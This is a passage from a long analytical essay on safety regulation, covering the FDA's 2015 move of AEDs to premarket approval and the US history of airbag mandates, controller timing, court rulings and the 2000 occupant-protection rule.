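An AED that is used once in decades must still work after sitting idle. By the time of the Home AED trial, the FDA had been receiving thousands of reports a year of AEDs that failed. It still cleared AEDs through the 510(k) route, although they were class III devices.

In January 2015, Healio's *FDA reevaluates safety of automated external defibrillators* reported that the FDA had counted about 72,000 failure reports from 2005 to September 2014, and 111 recalls covering more than two million units. According to the Federal Register, more than 40 recalls came after January 2011. The most common causes were poor control of design, purchasing, and checks on incoming parts. These are faults in making a reliable electrical product and have little to do with recognising fibrillation.

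The FDA had received a petition in 2009 to move AEDs down to class II, where they could have stayed on the 510(k) route permanently. But on 25 January 2011, a panel of outside advisers recommended keeping them in class III and requiring premarket approval. The panel pointed out that AEDs are life-saving devices and that the reports and recalls showed a need for more oversight. The FDA proposed this in March 2013, received 66 comments, and issued the final order on 29 January 2015. It republished the order five days later because the first version had left out a comment about skin reactions to the pads.

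### The objections and the FDA's replies

Many commenters argued that AEDs had already proved safe and effective, and that their wide distribution explained much of the improvement in survival. They warned that a costlier review would raise prices, slow innovation and make fewer AEDs available. The FDA accepted that manufacturers might pay more for regulation, but expected them to save money on recalls as quality improved. It also thought many manufacturers already had the data they needed, and it gave manufacturers extra time to prevent a shortage.

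Other commenters said that AEDs often fail because owners let the batteries or pads expire or skip the regular checks, so the money would be better spent on training and maintenance. The FDA agreed that both matter, but replied that its review had focused on faults in design and manufacture, which training would not fix.

The criticism of the FDA's numbers was harder to answer. The agency didn't know how many AEDs were in use, so it couldn't calculate a failure rate. One commenter's analysis found no significant rise in the rate of reports from 2007 to 2011. Two commenters said that most reports came from self-tests, which an AED runs while nobody is using it. A failed self-test may be useful, since the owner can replace the unit before anyone needs it. The FDA conceded much of this, but argued that some self-test failures point to faults that could also disable a unit in an emergency. The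 recalls were stronger evidence than the reports, because a recall normally means someone has identified a particular fault in a whole group of devices.

The FDA's best argument for requiring premarket approval was that the 510(k) process limited its powers. Under that process, it can't refuse clearance over bad manufacturing unless this is substantially likely to create a serious health risk. Manufacturers also had to submit a new 510(k) only for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to the FDA, many of the changes that led to recalls didn't meet that threshold, so the agency never saw them in advance. Under premarket approval, manufacturers would have had to report them first, and even a new supplier for a part requires a supplement.

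One commenter doubted that stricter review would help. AEDs use ordinary commercial components to keep prices down, and many of the recalls involved hidden defects in those parts that no reviewer would have found on paper. The FDA acknowledged that stricter review might not eliminate recalls. The history of ICDs supports the doubt, since the Sprint Fidelis and Riata leads both reached patients through supplements to approved devices. Premarket approval lets the FDA review a change before it reaches the public, but its reviewers may not recognise the danger.

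The order required little new proof that AEDs save lives. The FDA said that important innovations, such as new shock waveforms, had already come with clinical evidence under the 510(k) process, and that it did not expect this evidence to change much. It also rejected a commenter's proposal to apply the stricter rules only to AEDs for the public. The commenter had argued that professionals can recognise a malfunction and use other methods, while a bystander depends entirely on the machine. This distinction is reasonable, but a failure can also delay treatment by several minutes when an ambulance crew is using the AED.

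### Approvals, withdrawals and recalls since 2015

Manufacturers had until 4 May 2015 to list the models for which they would seek approval. FDA (2015) explained in a webinar that any unlisted model had to come off sale on that date. Manufacturers had until 3 August 2016 to apply for approval, and listed models could stay on sale while the FDA reviewed them.

The FDA advised owners to keep using AEDs that were already installed. These needed fresh pads and batteries, so the agency gave manufacturers of these accessories five years to apply for approval. When someone at the webinar asked what would happen to AEDs still in use after that, the FDA said it would reconsider nearer the time. Its public database doesn't list the models that manufacturers withdrew, so it can't show how much choice buyers lost.

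The reviews took very different lengths of time. ZOLL applied for approval of the AED Plus on 2 June 2016 and got it in just under a year. Philips had sold the FR3 since 2011, and the FDA approved it only in May 2020, more than five years after the order. The FR3's file relied heavily on older evidence. Its main trial of shocks outside hospital, published in 2000, used an earlier Philips model with the same waveform and type of algorithm. The shocks ended fibrillation in 53 of 54 patients, compared with 42 of 61 treated with older waveforms, but survival to hospital discharge did not differ.

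The supplements soon followed, and FDA records list 25 for the AED Plus. For all AEDs of this type, the FDA database lists 176 premarket approval decisions between 2021 and mid-2026, most of which must be for changes to existing devices.

Failure reports haven't fallen. The database has 73,512 for the five years from 2021 to 2025, slightly more than the FDA had counted in almost ten years before the order. AEDs haven't necessarily become less reliable, since more may be in use, manufacturers may report more readily, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same products. But the counts don't support the hope that premarket approval would quickly reduce failures.

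The recall record is more encouraging. The database lists 25 recalls from March 2021 to May 2026, or about five a year, compared with more than ten a year before the order. Twenty-four were in the middle danger class, one was in the mildest, and none was in the most serious. Stricter control of design changes may partly explain the drop, although a market with fewer models would also produce fewer recalls.

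Most of the problems reported since 2021 have been with the hardware. Failed self-tests account for 13,619 reports and units that would not turn on for 11,774, while only 434 involve a misinterpreted heart signal. The last figure is too low, because a bystander can see that an AED won't turn on but can't tell that it has misread a rhythm. Studies such as those in Boston and Paris found these errors only because physicians reviewed the recordings afterward.

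## How air bags became compulsory

An air bag controller has a few hundredths of a second to make a decision it can't reverse, whereas an AED can analyze a heart rhythm for several seconds and check it again two minutes later. From 1969 until Congress required air bags in 1991, American officials, carmakers and judges argued almost entirely about whether cars should have them, and left the firing decision to the carmakers.

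### How the controller decides

When a car hits something head-on, the car slows down but an unbelted occupant keeps moving forward at the original speed. The bag has to be full before the occupant reaches it, so the controller can't wait to measure the whole crash and must predict its severity from the first moments. According to the Traffic Accident Reconstruction Origin, a website about crash investigation, a typical full-width crash into a barrier lasts 80 to 120 milliseconds, and the bag takes about 30 milliseconds to fill.

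The controller relies mainly on an accelerometer, which measures how sharply the car is slowing down, in multiples of the acceleration due to gravity (*g*). By adding up the readings over time, the controller calculates the velocity change, the speed the car has lost since the impact began. This helps it tell a crash from a pothole. Suppose a pothole jolts the sensor at 30 *g* for 2 milliseconds, while a crash slows the car at 20 *g* for 20 milliseconds. The pothole produces the higher peak, but a velocity change of only 1.3 mph, compared with 8.8 mph in the crash.

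Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* puts the usual threshold for firing at a 12 mph crash into a concrete barrier, or a 24 mph crash into a stopped car of similar weight. (These are about equally severe, because two cars of equal weight that collide and stay together move at half the original speed.) SlashGear's *Here's The Speed That A Vehicle's Air Bags Will Typically Deploy At* reports that NHTSA gives a range of 8 to 14 mph into a fixed obstacle. In the design Invention & Technology describes, the bag inflates only if a crash sensor at the front of the car and a "safing" sensor, usually in the passenger compartment, both detect the impact. Requiring both reduces false alarms, as the pair of tests in the second ICD model did.

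### Five inches minus 30 milliseconds

To set the deadline for firing, designers traditionally used a rule known as "5 inches minus 30 milliseconds". They worked out when an unbelted occupant would have moved 5 inches forward inside the car, then subtracted the 30 milliseconds the bag needs to inflate. If the car slows at a constant rate *a*, the occupant moves a distance *d* = ½*at*² relative to the car in time *t*. The deadline is therefore

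√(2*d* ÷ *a*) − 30 milliseconds.

Five inches is 0.127 metres, and 20 g is about 196 metres per second squared, so the occupant covers the distance in about 36 milliseconds.

| Constant deceleration | Time to move 5 inches | Time left to decide | Speed lost by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 36 ms | 6 ms | 2.6 mph |
| 10 g | 51 ms | 21 ms | 4.6 mph |

A car that hits a wall at 30 mph has lost less than a sixth of its speed by the time the air bag must fire, whether it slows at 10 g or 20 g. A single threshold for speed lost doesn't work well for both crashes. If the controller fires once the car has lost 4.6 mph, it meets the deadline in the 10 g crash but is more than 4 milliseconds late in the 20 g crash. If it fires at a loss of 2.6 mph, it is in time for both, but it will also fire when someone drives into a wall at 5 mph while parking. The controller has to measure how quickly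 the car is slowing as well as how much speed it has lost.

Real crashes are harder to judge because deceleration rises and falls as different parts of the car crumple. If it starts at zero and rises by 10 g every 20 milliseconds, the occupant takes 54 milliseconds to move 5 inches, which gives the controller 24 milliseconds to decide. But the car loses only 0.2 mph in the first 6 milliseconds and about 3 mph by the deadline, so there is little to measure for most of the extra time. The rule also uses the same figure for the space in front of the occupant in every car. *Airbag Sensor Fire Time* (Shokoohi, 1995) proposed setting the deadline from the full record of deceleration in a crash and the space available in the particular vehicle.

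Early controllers could analyse little of this. Mahmud and Alrabady (1995), in *A new decision making algorithm for airbag control*, wrote that most air bag systems of the time still used mechanical sensors spread around the car. These were expensive, hard to calibrate and poor at triggering air bags on time in different types of crash. Carmakers could save money by using one sensor in the passenger compartment, but *Electronic Sensing of Automobile Crashes for Airbag Deployment* warned in 1991 that such systems sometimes fired too late or not at all. Once the signal was digital, engineers could apply almost any formula to it. Allen (1992), in *Power-Rate Crash Sensing Method for Safety Device Actuation*, combined acceleration, velocity and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), and smoothed the signal to avoid needless firing.

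Nobody settled on a single best formula. *Air Bag Deployment Criteria* (2014), an article for forensic examiners, found that methods varied greatly from one patent to another. False alarms also remained a problem. Rosenbluth (2003) examined the parts of one single-sensor system and concluded that it had responded to an impact below its threshold.

Cho, Choi and Lee (2011), in *Design of an Airbag Deployment Algorithm Based on Precrash Information*, blamed many errors on the crash tests used to design the algorithms. Because these tests are expensive, carmakers run a limited number of standard ones, and an algorithm tuned to them may misjudge a different kind of crash. Driving off road or a hard knock to the control unit can also produce a signal like that of a crash. Some engineers had proposed using radar to detect obstacles ahead and then lowering the threshold for firing, but Cho and colleagues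 pointed out that this could make the bag fire in a light bump or a near miss. They instead used radar to predict the type of crash and left the threshold unchanged. This made firing more reliable in their simulations using data from real crash tests.

### Belts that people did not wear

John Hetrick applied for the first patent on an air bag for cars in 1952, but regulators took little interest until seat belts disappointed them. Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash, only required seat belts when it was issued in 1967. On 2 July 1969 the government announced that it was considering making air bags compulsory and hoped to see them in new cars by January 1972. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm Mut. Auto*, counted about 60 official notices in which the government "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now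 rescinded again" the requirement.

The government formally required a "passive restraint", meaning anything that protects occupants without any action on their part, rather than an air bag specifically. The main alternative to the air bag was a belt that fastened itself as the door closed. The case for automatic protection was that people didn't use the belts they had. Judge John Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Department of Transportation et al., Respondents*, reported that 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts, and only 1 to 5 percent wore a lap and shoulder belt together. He also noted that belts did not suit many people, including small children and pregnant women, and that an air bag spreads the force of a crash over more of the body.

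The carmakers answered that belts worked better and that the government should get people to wear them. They had good evidence for the first point. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 mph. Belts also help when a car rolls over or hits several things in a row. Air bags, which deflate within half a second, help much less in those crashes.

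Both sides could be right, because the comparison depends on how many people buckle up. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by 45 percent. In 1984 the government thought that 12.5 percent of people in front seats wore their belts. At that rate, belts would prevent only about 6 percent of the deaths that would occur if nobody wore them (0.125 × 0.45), and any automatic device that cut everyone's risk by more than that would do better. If two-thirds of people wore belts, the device would have to cut the risk by 30 percent to match them. (This assumes that people who wear belts have the same kinds of crashes as people who don't.)

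The dispute therefore depended mainly on a prediction of how many people would wear seat belts. The forecast before the court in 1972 was that neither laws nor gadgets would raise belt use above 60 percent, but it had reached 66.9 percent by 1997, according to state surveys. The carmakers had been right that belt use could rise, but it took about 25 years, and people who didn't wear belts kept dying in the meantime.

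The government's estimates of the benefit also proved too high. In 1977 NHTSA expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in 1980 it expected 9,000. By 2000 it estimated that air bags would eventually save just over 3,200 lives a year, which is still a large benefit for a single safety device. Much of the difference probably comes from the rise in belt use, since an air bag adds less protection for someone already wearing a belt.

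Carmakers also raised doubts about cost and reliability. In 1984 the government estimated that full front air bags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace after they fired, which might lead some owners to drive without them. The manufacturers had told the court in 1972 that sensors might be unreliable and that a bag could injure an occupant who was out of position. One supplier, Eaton, expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future". Peck accepted such assurances as evidence that the remaining problems were manageable. They were too optimistic. By April 2000 NHTSA had confirmed 158 deaths caused by air bags, 92 of them of children.

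### The rule that failed because of its dummy

In March 1971, NHTSA issued a version of Standard 208 that gave carmakers until August 1973 to provide passive protection in front seats. The agency later let them use belts with a lock on the ignition instead until August 1975. To show compliance, a carmaker would crash a car into a fixed barrier at 30 mph with instrumented dummies inside. The dummies' readings had to stay below set injury limits. By the final stage, cars would also have to pass angled, side and rollover tests.

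Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. They argued that the 1966 safety act did not let the government require technology that was still under development. The court disagreed, reasoning that a rule limited to existing devices would let the companies set the pace of improvement, which Congress had passed the act to change. It also accepted that the agency was entitled to choose automatic protection over seat belts.

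The carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy. The act requires every safety standard to be "objective", which Peck defined to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that the results must come from instruments and not from anyone's opinion. The dummy's specification didn't meet this requirement because it allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and it left similar freedom in the construction of the head and chest. Two laboratories could therefore follow the instructions exactly, test identical cars and reach opposite results.

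NHTSA had admitted that the specification was incomplete. It offered to disregard a car's failure in the agency's test if the car had properly passed the carmaker's own test and the agency concluded that differences between dummies explained the conflict. Peck called this protection "illusory" because it depended on the agency's judgement about the cause. He ruled that the government could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time.

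Judge William Miller, who dissented on this point, argued that "objective" meant only that a standard must be measurable, and that the law treated the safety standard separately from the method of checking it. In his view, the limits on injury could stand while engineers improved the test dummy. He warned that the decision would postpone a promising safety device indefinitely.

Miller was right about the delay. The court told NHTSA to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a proper dummy, and NHTSA said in a later letter that the dummy had been its main focus since the ruling. But Peck's demand was sensible, because carmakers certify their own cars and face penalties if the cars fail the government's test. Without a repeatable test, a carmaker could not know whether its cars were legal.

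### Suspension, revival and withdrawal

While they waited, most carmakers chose to install a lock that stopped the engine from starting until the front occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring the lock or accepting it as a way to comply, and gave itself the power to veto any future passive restraint rule. For the next decade, fear of another public revolt influenced almost every decision about air bags.

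In June 1976 the Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, reopened the question. The Department of Transportation (1976) announced options that included requiring carmakers to offer passive restraints to buyers of some models. That December, Coleman suspended the requirement. He accepted that the technology was ready and affordable, but he expected people to resist it, so he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars to win them over.

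His successor, Brock Adams, cancelled the demonstration within months. In 1977 Adams issued a new rule that would have put passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. The rule survived a court challenge, and Congress did not veto it.

Andrew Lewis, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Transportation, withdrew the rule in 1981, before any car had to comply. NHTSA cited a change in carmakers' plans, not a failure of air bags. In 1977 the agency had expected 60 percent of new cars to have air bags and 40 percent automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and most of these would be belts that people could easily detach and leave detached. The agency could no longer predict that the rule would protect many more people, and it thought the $1 billion cost would turn the public against safety rules.

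The performance rule had let carmakers choose the cheapest device that would pass the test. A detachable belt could protect a test dummy because it stayed fastened throughout the test, but people in real cars could detach it.

### State Farm and the 1984 compromise

The insurer State Farm and an association of insurers sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily in dropping the rule without considering air bags. "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option," Justice White wrote. He reasoned that if detachable belts were useless, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them and require air bags, which the agency still regarded as effective.

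The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. White's majority thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Someone has to remember to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who buckled up only occasionally might use it much more. Surveys of drivers with automatic belts had found usage more than twice as high as with ordinary ones. Justice William Rehnquist replied that the agency had good reason to distrust those surveys, because the owners had chosen to buy the belts and the cars had ignition locks. His argument seems stronger, since neither condition would hold under a rule covering every car.

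The Supreme Court required the agency to give adequate reasons for withdrawing a safety rule, as it must for adopting one. It sent the matter back for another decision without ordering anyone to install air bags. The agency would have had much less to explain if it had never proposed air bags.

Elizabeth Dole, the next Secretary, issued a new rule in 1984. It required passive restraints in 10 percent of each carmaker's new cars from September 1986, then 25 percent, 40 percent and finally all of them from September 1989. Carmakers could still choose between air bags and automatic belts, but a car with an air bag counted as one and a half cars toward the targets. A company that used only air bags could therefore meet the first target with bags in 6.7 percent of its cars.

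The requirement would lapse if two-thirds of the states passed suitable laws by September 1989 making people wear seat belts, because belts that people wore would save about as many lives for less money. Too few states did so, and the requirement stayed.

Carmakers then began to change their minds. In *Safety Sells*, a history published with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Albaum (2005) explains that Ford and General Motors had helped develop air bags but opposed rules requiring passive restraints. In the early 1990s they found that driver air bags helped sell cars, because customers thought them safer than automatic belts. Although Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for air bags, he gives the market much of the credit. Regulation probably helped create that market by getting enough air bags onto the road for buyers to notice them.

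In 1991 Congress ended the choice by requiring air bags for both the driver and the front passenger. The requirement applied to all new cars from the 1998 model year and to light trucks by September 1998, 29 years after the first notice.

### A test of the dummy, not of the algorithm

None of these rules required carmakers to submit their firing algorithms for approval. Like other vehicle standards, they set a test and left the engineering to the manufacturer. The algorithm affects the result, because the dummy's readings are usually worse when the bag fires late. But the test can't show how close the algorithm came to the wrong decision, or what it would do in a different crash.

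The test also barely measures specificity. A controller that fired at every pothole could pass a 30 mph barrier test, since the bag should fire in that crash. The rhythm libraries for AEDs, by contrast, include hundreds of recordings for which the machine must withhold a shock. NHTSA came close to a similar test in November 1970, when it proposed that air bags should not fire in impacts below 15 mph. Peck's account of the rule that followed lists no such limit.

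There are good reasons to test the outcome. Occupants care about whether they are injured, and a rule that prescribed a formula in 1971 might have locked carmakers into mechanical sensors. Instead, they could switch to digital ones without asking the government. Carmakers also had their own reasons to prevent needless firing, which annoys customers and leads to expensive repairs, and a dangerous tendency to misfire could still lead to a recall as a safety defect.

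The drawback is that a handful of staged crashes has to represent a huge variety of real ones. A full-width crash into a solid barrier is probably among the easier ones for a controller to detect, because the deceleration builds quickly. Hitting a pole or the corner of another car can produce a weaker signal at first, even if the crash later becomes severe. The ICD's reviewers at least had to consider the rule by which it detected fibrillation, whereas the government could find that a car had passed without knowing what rule its air bag controller used.

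### How a phased rule blocked some lawsuits

The 1984 rule's gradual schedule later mattered in a lawsuit against Honda. In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her lap and shoulder belts, but the car had no air bag or other passive restraint. Honda had met its 10 percent target with other models. Geier and her parents sued, arguing that Honda had been negligent in designing the car without a driver's air bag.

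In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Honda could not be held liable for selling a 1987 car without an air bag. Under the safety act, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability under common law, the law that judges develop through cases. A standard is usually a minimum, so a jury can find that a careful company should have done more. But Justice Stephen Breyer's majority held that the 1984 rule was more than a minimum, because the government had deliberately chosen a mix of devices and a gradual start. It wanted to give carmakers time to cut costs and fix safety problems, to compare the devices in use, and to avoid a public backlash like the one against the ignition lock. A general duty to fit air bags in 1987 would have conflicted with that plan.

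Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, argued that the rule set no limit on how many air bags a company could install and gave extra credit for them, so he could not see how a lawsuit that encouraged more air bags would frustrate it. Breyer replied that the government hadn't needed a limit, because the danger to its mix of restraints was that carmakers would install too few air bags. This explains the missing limit, but it also supports Stevens's argument, since a lawsuit would have pushed carmakers in the direction the government wanted. Breyer's argument about timing was better. The rule required a passive restraint of any kind in one car out of ten, while Geier's claim implied an air bag in every similar car.

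Honda was protected because the government had decided that the industry as a whole should move slowly. No official had reviewed Geier's Accord or decided that it was safe without an air bag. In *Riegel*, the later medical device case, the company was protected because the FDA had reviewed its particular product.

The protection from lawsuits is narrower than it first appeared. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule that let carmakers choose which type of seat belt to install in some rear seats. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Regulation Does Not Pre-empt Tort Claim* explains that the government had offered the choice because of cost and design. Preserving that choice was not a significant aim of the rule, so the lawsuit could proceed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to correct courts that had read *Geier* as blocking a suit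 whenever an agency gives manufacturers options.

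## Air bags that killed children, and the rule of 2000

By the spring of 2000, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 people in the United States since 1986. Its investigators had attributed 158 deaths to air bags (92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers) and were looking into another 38.

That is about 34 people saved for each one killed, but the ratio was 75 to one for drivers and only about eight to one for front-seat passengers. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, reports that by late 1995 statistics showed a significantly higher risk of death for children aged 12 and under in seats with air bags than in seats without them. From 1990 to 2003, 351 children died in frontal crashes in seats with first-generation air bags, and the bag killed 146 of them, or 42 percent. For drivers the share was 78 of 29,361, well under 1 percent.

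### How NHTSA estimates the lives saved

Investigators confirmed each death caused by an air bag by examining a crash that the person should have survived. Nobody can identify the people an air bag saved, so NHTSA calculates their number from death rates in cars with and without air bags. Kahane explains that the agency first compares vehicles of the same model built just before and just after the maker added a safety device. This comparison gives the device's effectiveness, the percentage by which it reduces deaths. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) reports that air bags reduce driver deaths by 31 percent in purely frontal crashes and 11 percent in all crashes.

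If *D* drivers died in cars with air bags and the effectiveness is *e*, then *D* ÷ (1 − *e*) would have died without them. The number saved is the difference:

*D* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*).

With 1,000 deaths and an effectiveness of 11 percent, air bags saved about 124 drivers. At 9 percent they would have saved 99, so a small error in the percentage changes the total by a fifth. Unlike the investigators' list, the comparison of death rates includes everyone the bags killed, even in severe crashes where nobody could tell whether the bag or the crash was to blame. Missed deaths therefore can't explain the benefit to drivers.

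### Why being close to the bag is so dangerous

An air bag opens with most force at the start, because it has so little time to fill. That force can kill someone who is too close, though the same bag would cushion a person a few inches farther back. NHTSA describes two ways the bag can kill. In the "punch-out" effect, the bag and its cover strike someone who is against the cover as it bursts open. In the "membrane" effect, the unfolding fabric wraps around the person and then expands rapidly into its full shape.

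Eighteen of the 92 children were infants in rear-facing seats, which hold a baby's head next to the dashboard. Nearly all of the other 74 had no restraint, and most slid forward when the driver braked before the crash. The children died of head or neck injuries. Drivers were at risk if they sat very close to the wheel, as short people often do, or moved forward because they weren't wearing a belt. Investigators knew that only 18 of the 60 dead drivers had been properly belted.

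Most of the crashes in which air bags killed children were mild. NHTSA estimated the car's loss of speed in 24 of the first 32. It was 15 mph or less in 20 of those 24, including eight in which it was 10 mph or less.

In their timing rule, the designers had assumed that an occupant would have 5 inches to move before the bag was full, but a child thrown against the dashboard by braking had already used up that distance. The controller had no information about who was in the seat, and the bag could kill the passenger even when the controller assessed the crash exactly as its engineers intended.

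### What the crash test left out

The 30 mph barrier tests used dummies the size of an average man, belted in one test and unbelted in another. Kahane explains that the bag had to fill quickly with enough gas to cushion a large unbelted person, so some designs had high initial pressure and speed. No test put a child or a small woman close to the bag, so a bag could pass no matter how hard it would have hit them.

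In August 1996 the American Automobile Manufacturers Association, a trade group, blamed the test. It told NHTSA in a petition that the test "directly dictates the level of the air bag's inflator power". Experience in Australia partly supports this. Holden, a General Motors brand there, designed its air bags to work with seat belts, which more than 95 percent of Australians wore. Its bags opened more gently and reduced moderate or worse injuries among belted drivers by 39 percent, compared with 22 percent for American bags.

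But the test did not require a powerful bag in a mild crash. NHTSA pointed out that the standard set no minimum speed for firing and already allowed inflators with two power levels, as well as devices that turned the bag off for a child. The agency thought most cars could pass the unbelted test at up to 16 mph without an air bag. Yet a representative American bag might fire in a crash as slow as 9 mph and would always fire at 14 mph. For Holden's bags, those thresholds were 12.4 and 17.4 mph, so a bag with Holden's settings would probably not have fired in the eight mildest crashes that killed children.

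Carmakers set the firing speed low to prevent serious face and head injuries in moderate crashes. Many cars also still had mechanical sensors, and a higher threshold could delay their signal and leave even less time to inflate the bag. But carmakers had known about the danger to children since at least 1969, when they raised it at NHTSA's first public meeting on the subject. By the mid-1970s, several had reported good results from inflators with more than one power level.

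In 1984 NHTSA also recognized, in its own analysis, that a small number of children might be at greater risk from the bag than from the crash. The agency listed several possible technical remedies but concluded that the benefits of air bags far outweighed these isolated cases. It then adopted a standard with no test for children. The crash test pushed carmakers toward powerful bags, but it seems to have mattered at least as much that they got no credit under the standard for spending money to protect a child near the bag.

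### Warnings, labels and switches

In 1991 NHTSA warned parents about using child seats in cars with air bags, two years before it confirmed the first case of a child killed by an air bag. The warnings grew stronger as the deaths increased. In 1996 carmakers, insurers and safety groups pledged almost $10 million for a campaign to move children to the back seat and persuade everyone to wear a seat belt. According to NHTSA, 78 percent of parents that year thought it safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an air bag, and by 2002 only 18 percent did. The share who said they put infants in the front fell from 16 percent to 1 percent in four years.

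NHTSA also required more striking warning labels, in new cars from February 1997 and on child seats from that May. In vehicles with no back seat, or one too small for an infant seat, carmakers could install a switch that turned off the passenger bag. NHTSA later allowed dealers to add switches to existing cars for people at special risk, if the agency approved the request. A switch gives the decision back to a person before any crash, but that person must remember to turn the bag off for a child and on again for an adult.

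### A gentler test in 1997

On 19 March 1997 NHTSA temporarily let carmakers replace the unbelted crash test with a sled test. The car, or the part of it around the occupants, sits on a sled that slows from 30 mph without hitting anything. The deceleration rises and falls in a smooth curve, and for a curve of this shape

speed lost = (2 ÷ π) × peak deceleration × duration.

The trade association first proposed a deceleration that peaked at 15 *g* and lasted 143 milliseconds, which removes 30 mph. NHTSA tried this on a 1993 Ford Taurus with unbelted dummies and no working air bags, and both dummies stayed within the injury limits. The association then proposed a peak of about 17 *g* over 125 milliseconds, which removes the same speed more abruptly. One car still narrowly passed without an air bag, so NHTSA added limits on neck forces, which its tests showed a car could meet only with an air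 bag.

NHTSA later judged the sled test roughly equivalent to a 22 mph crash into a barrier. Because energy rises with the square of speed, such a crash has only about half the energy of one at 30 mph. The sled test also fired every bag at a fixed moment, so it bypassed the controller's decision. By the start of the 1999 model year, carmakers had used the test to certify about 99 percent of their vehicles.

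The agency estimated that, once every vehicle had air bags, the sled test could prevent up to 83 of a projected 90 deaths a year among forward-facing children. But it estimated that weaker bags would fail to save between 336 and 986 unbelted teenagers and adults whom stronger bags would have saved. The carmakers' association disagreed, predicting that weaker bags would save 30 to 200 small adults a year and result in at most eight deaths among large ones.

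NHTSA argued that the change was right even if it caused more deaths than it prevented. It said that a safety device should not kill people in crashes that would otherwise have left them unhurt, and that unbelted adults could protect themselves by buckling up, while young children depended on others. It also feared that the deaths of children would turn the public against air bags, which would lead to many more deaths in the long run.

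The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, and the Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings objected that there were better remedies. They wanted bags to fire only at higher speeds, and the Parents' Coalition also wanted NHTSA to require switches. Either measure would protect children without weakening the bag in a severe crash. NHTSA's best reply was that carmakers could start selling weaker bags within six to nine months, while replacing mechanical sensors would take at least two years and inflators with two power levels wouldn't be ready before September 1998.

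The feared losses did not appear. Kahane found no significant difference between the old and new bags in the overall risk of death in frontal crashes, for drivers or for passengers aged 13 and over, even among unbelted people. One reason is that carmakers weakened the bags less than expected. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13 percent in both drivers' and passengers' bags, and the rate at which pressure built up fell by 24 percent in drivers' bags and 18 percent in passengers' bags. Many companies also moved the bag farther from the occupant or changed how it was folded.

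NHTSA found that cars with the new bags typically still passed the old 30 mph crash test with the average-man dummy, by about the same margin as before. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old bags had to be as powerful as they were to pass the test. The sled test probably helped mainly by speeding up certification, since a company can run many more sled tests than crash tests in the same time.

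### Separating better bags from better seating

NHTSA compared 1998 models with 1996 and 1997 models over their first 27 months on the road. Deaths caused by air bags fell from 1.43 to 0.48 per million registered vehicles, a drop of 66 percent. But families had also moved young children to the back seat. Among infants and toddlers in fatal crashes involving cars with passenger air bags, the share in the back rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999. The share in front therefore fell by about two-thirds, which would have prevented many deaths even if the air bags had stayed the same.

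Kahane separated the two effects by comparing old and new bags during the same calendar years, when parents driving either kind of car had heard the same warnings. The table covers children aged 12 and under whom air bags killed in crashes they should have survived.

| Years and type of bag | Deaths | Vehicle-years | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997, first generation | 65 | 73 million | 887 |
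| 1998–2003, first generation | 75 | 213 million | 353 |
| 1998–2003, certified by sled test | 15 | 244 million | 62 |

In cars with the old bags, the death rate fell by 60 percent between the two periods. The bags had not changed, so most of this drop was probably due to safer seating and more use of restraints. In the later period, the rate was 83 percent lower with the new bags than with the old ones. Together, the two reductions come to 93 percent (0.40 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07).

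Because the counts are small, the newer bags' true advantage could be anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent. The estimate may also be a little high if owners of older cars were more likely to let children ride unbelted in front. Even so, the advantage is far larger than the 44 percent NHTSA had predicted for children aged one to 12. Air bag deaths also fell by 70 percent among drivers and 42 percent among adult and teenage passengers. A fairly modest weakening of the bags, along with the other design changes, removed most of the danger with no measurable harm to adults, which suggests that carmakers could have made these changes years earlier.

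### The tests in the 2000 rule

In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to find a permanent way to improve protection for people of different sizes, belted or not, while minimising the harm from air bags. The rule NHTSA issued on 12 May 2000 replaced the sled test. It also added four test dummies to the one representing an average man: a small woman weighing 110 pounds, and children aged six, three and one.

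| Test | Dummies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid barrier, no belts | Average man, small woman | 20 to 25 mph |
| Rigid barrier, belts | Average man, small woman | Up to 30 mph, later 35 for the man |
| Soft barrier hit off-centre, belts | Small woman | Up to 25 mph |
| Passenger bag, car stationary | One-, three- and six-year-old children | Bag turns off or opens gently |
| Driver's bag, car stationary | Small woman against the wheel | Bag opens gently |

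Carmakers had to phase in most of these requirements between September 2003 and September 2006. The 35 mph test with the male dummy followed from 2007 to 2010. Hollowell, a former NHTSA research director, writes that in August 2006 the agency also raised the test speed for the belted small female dummy to 35 mph.

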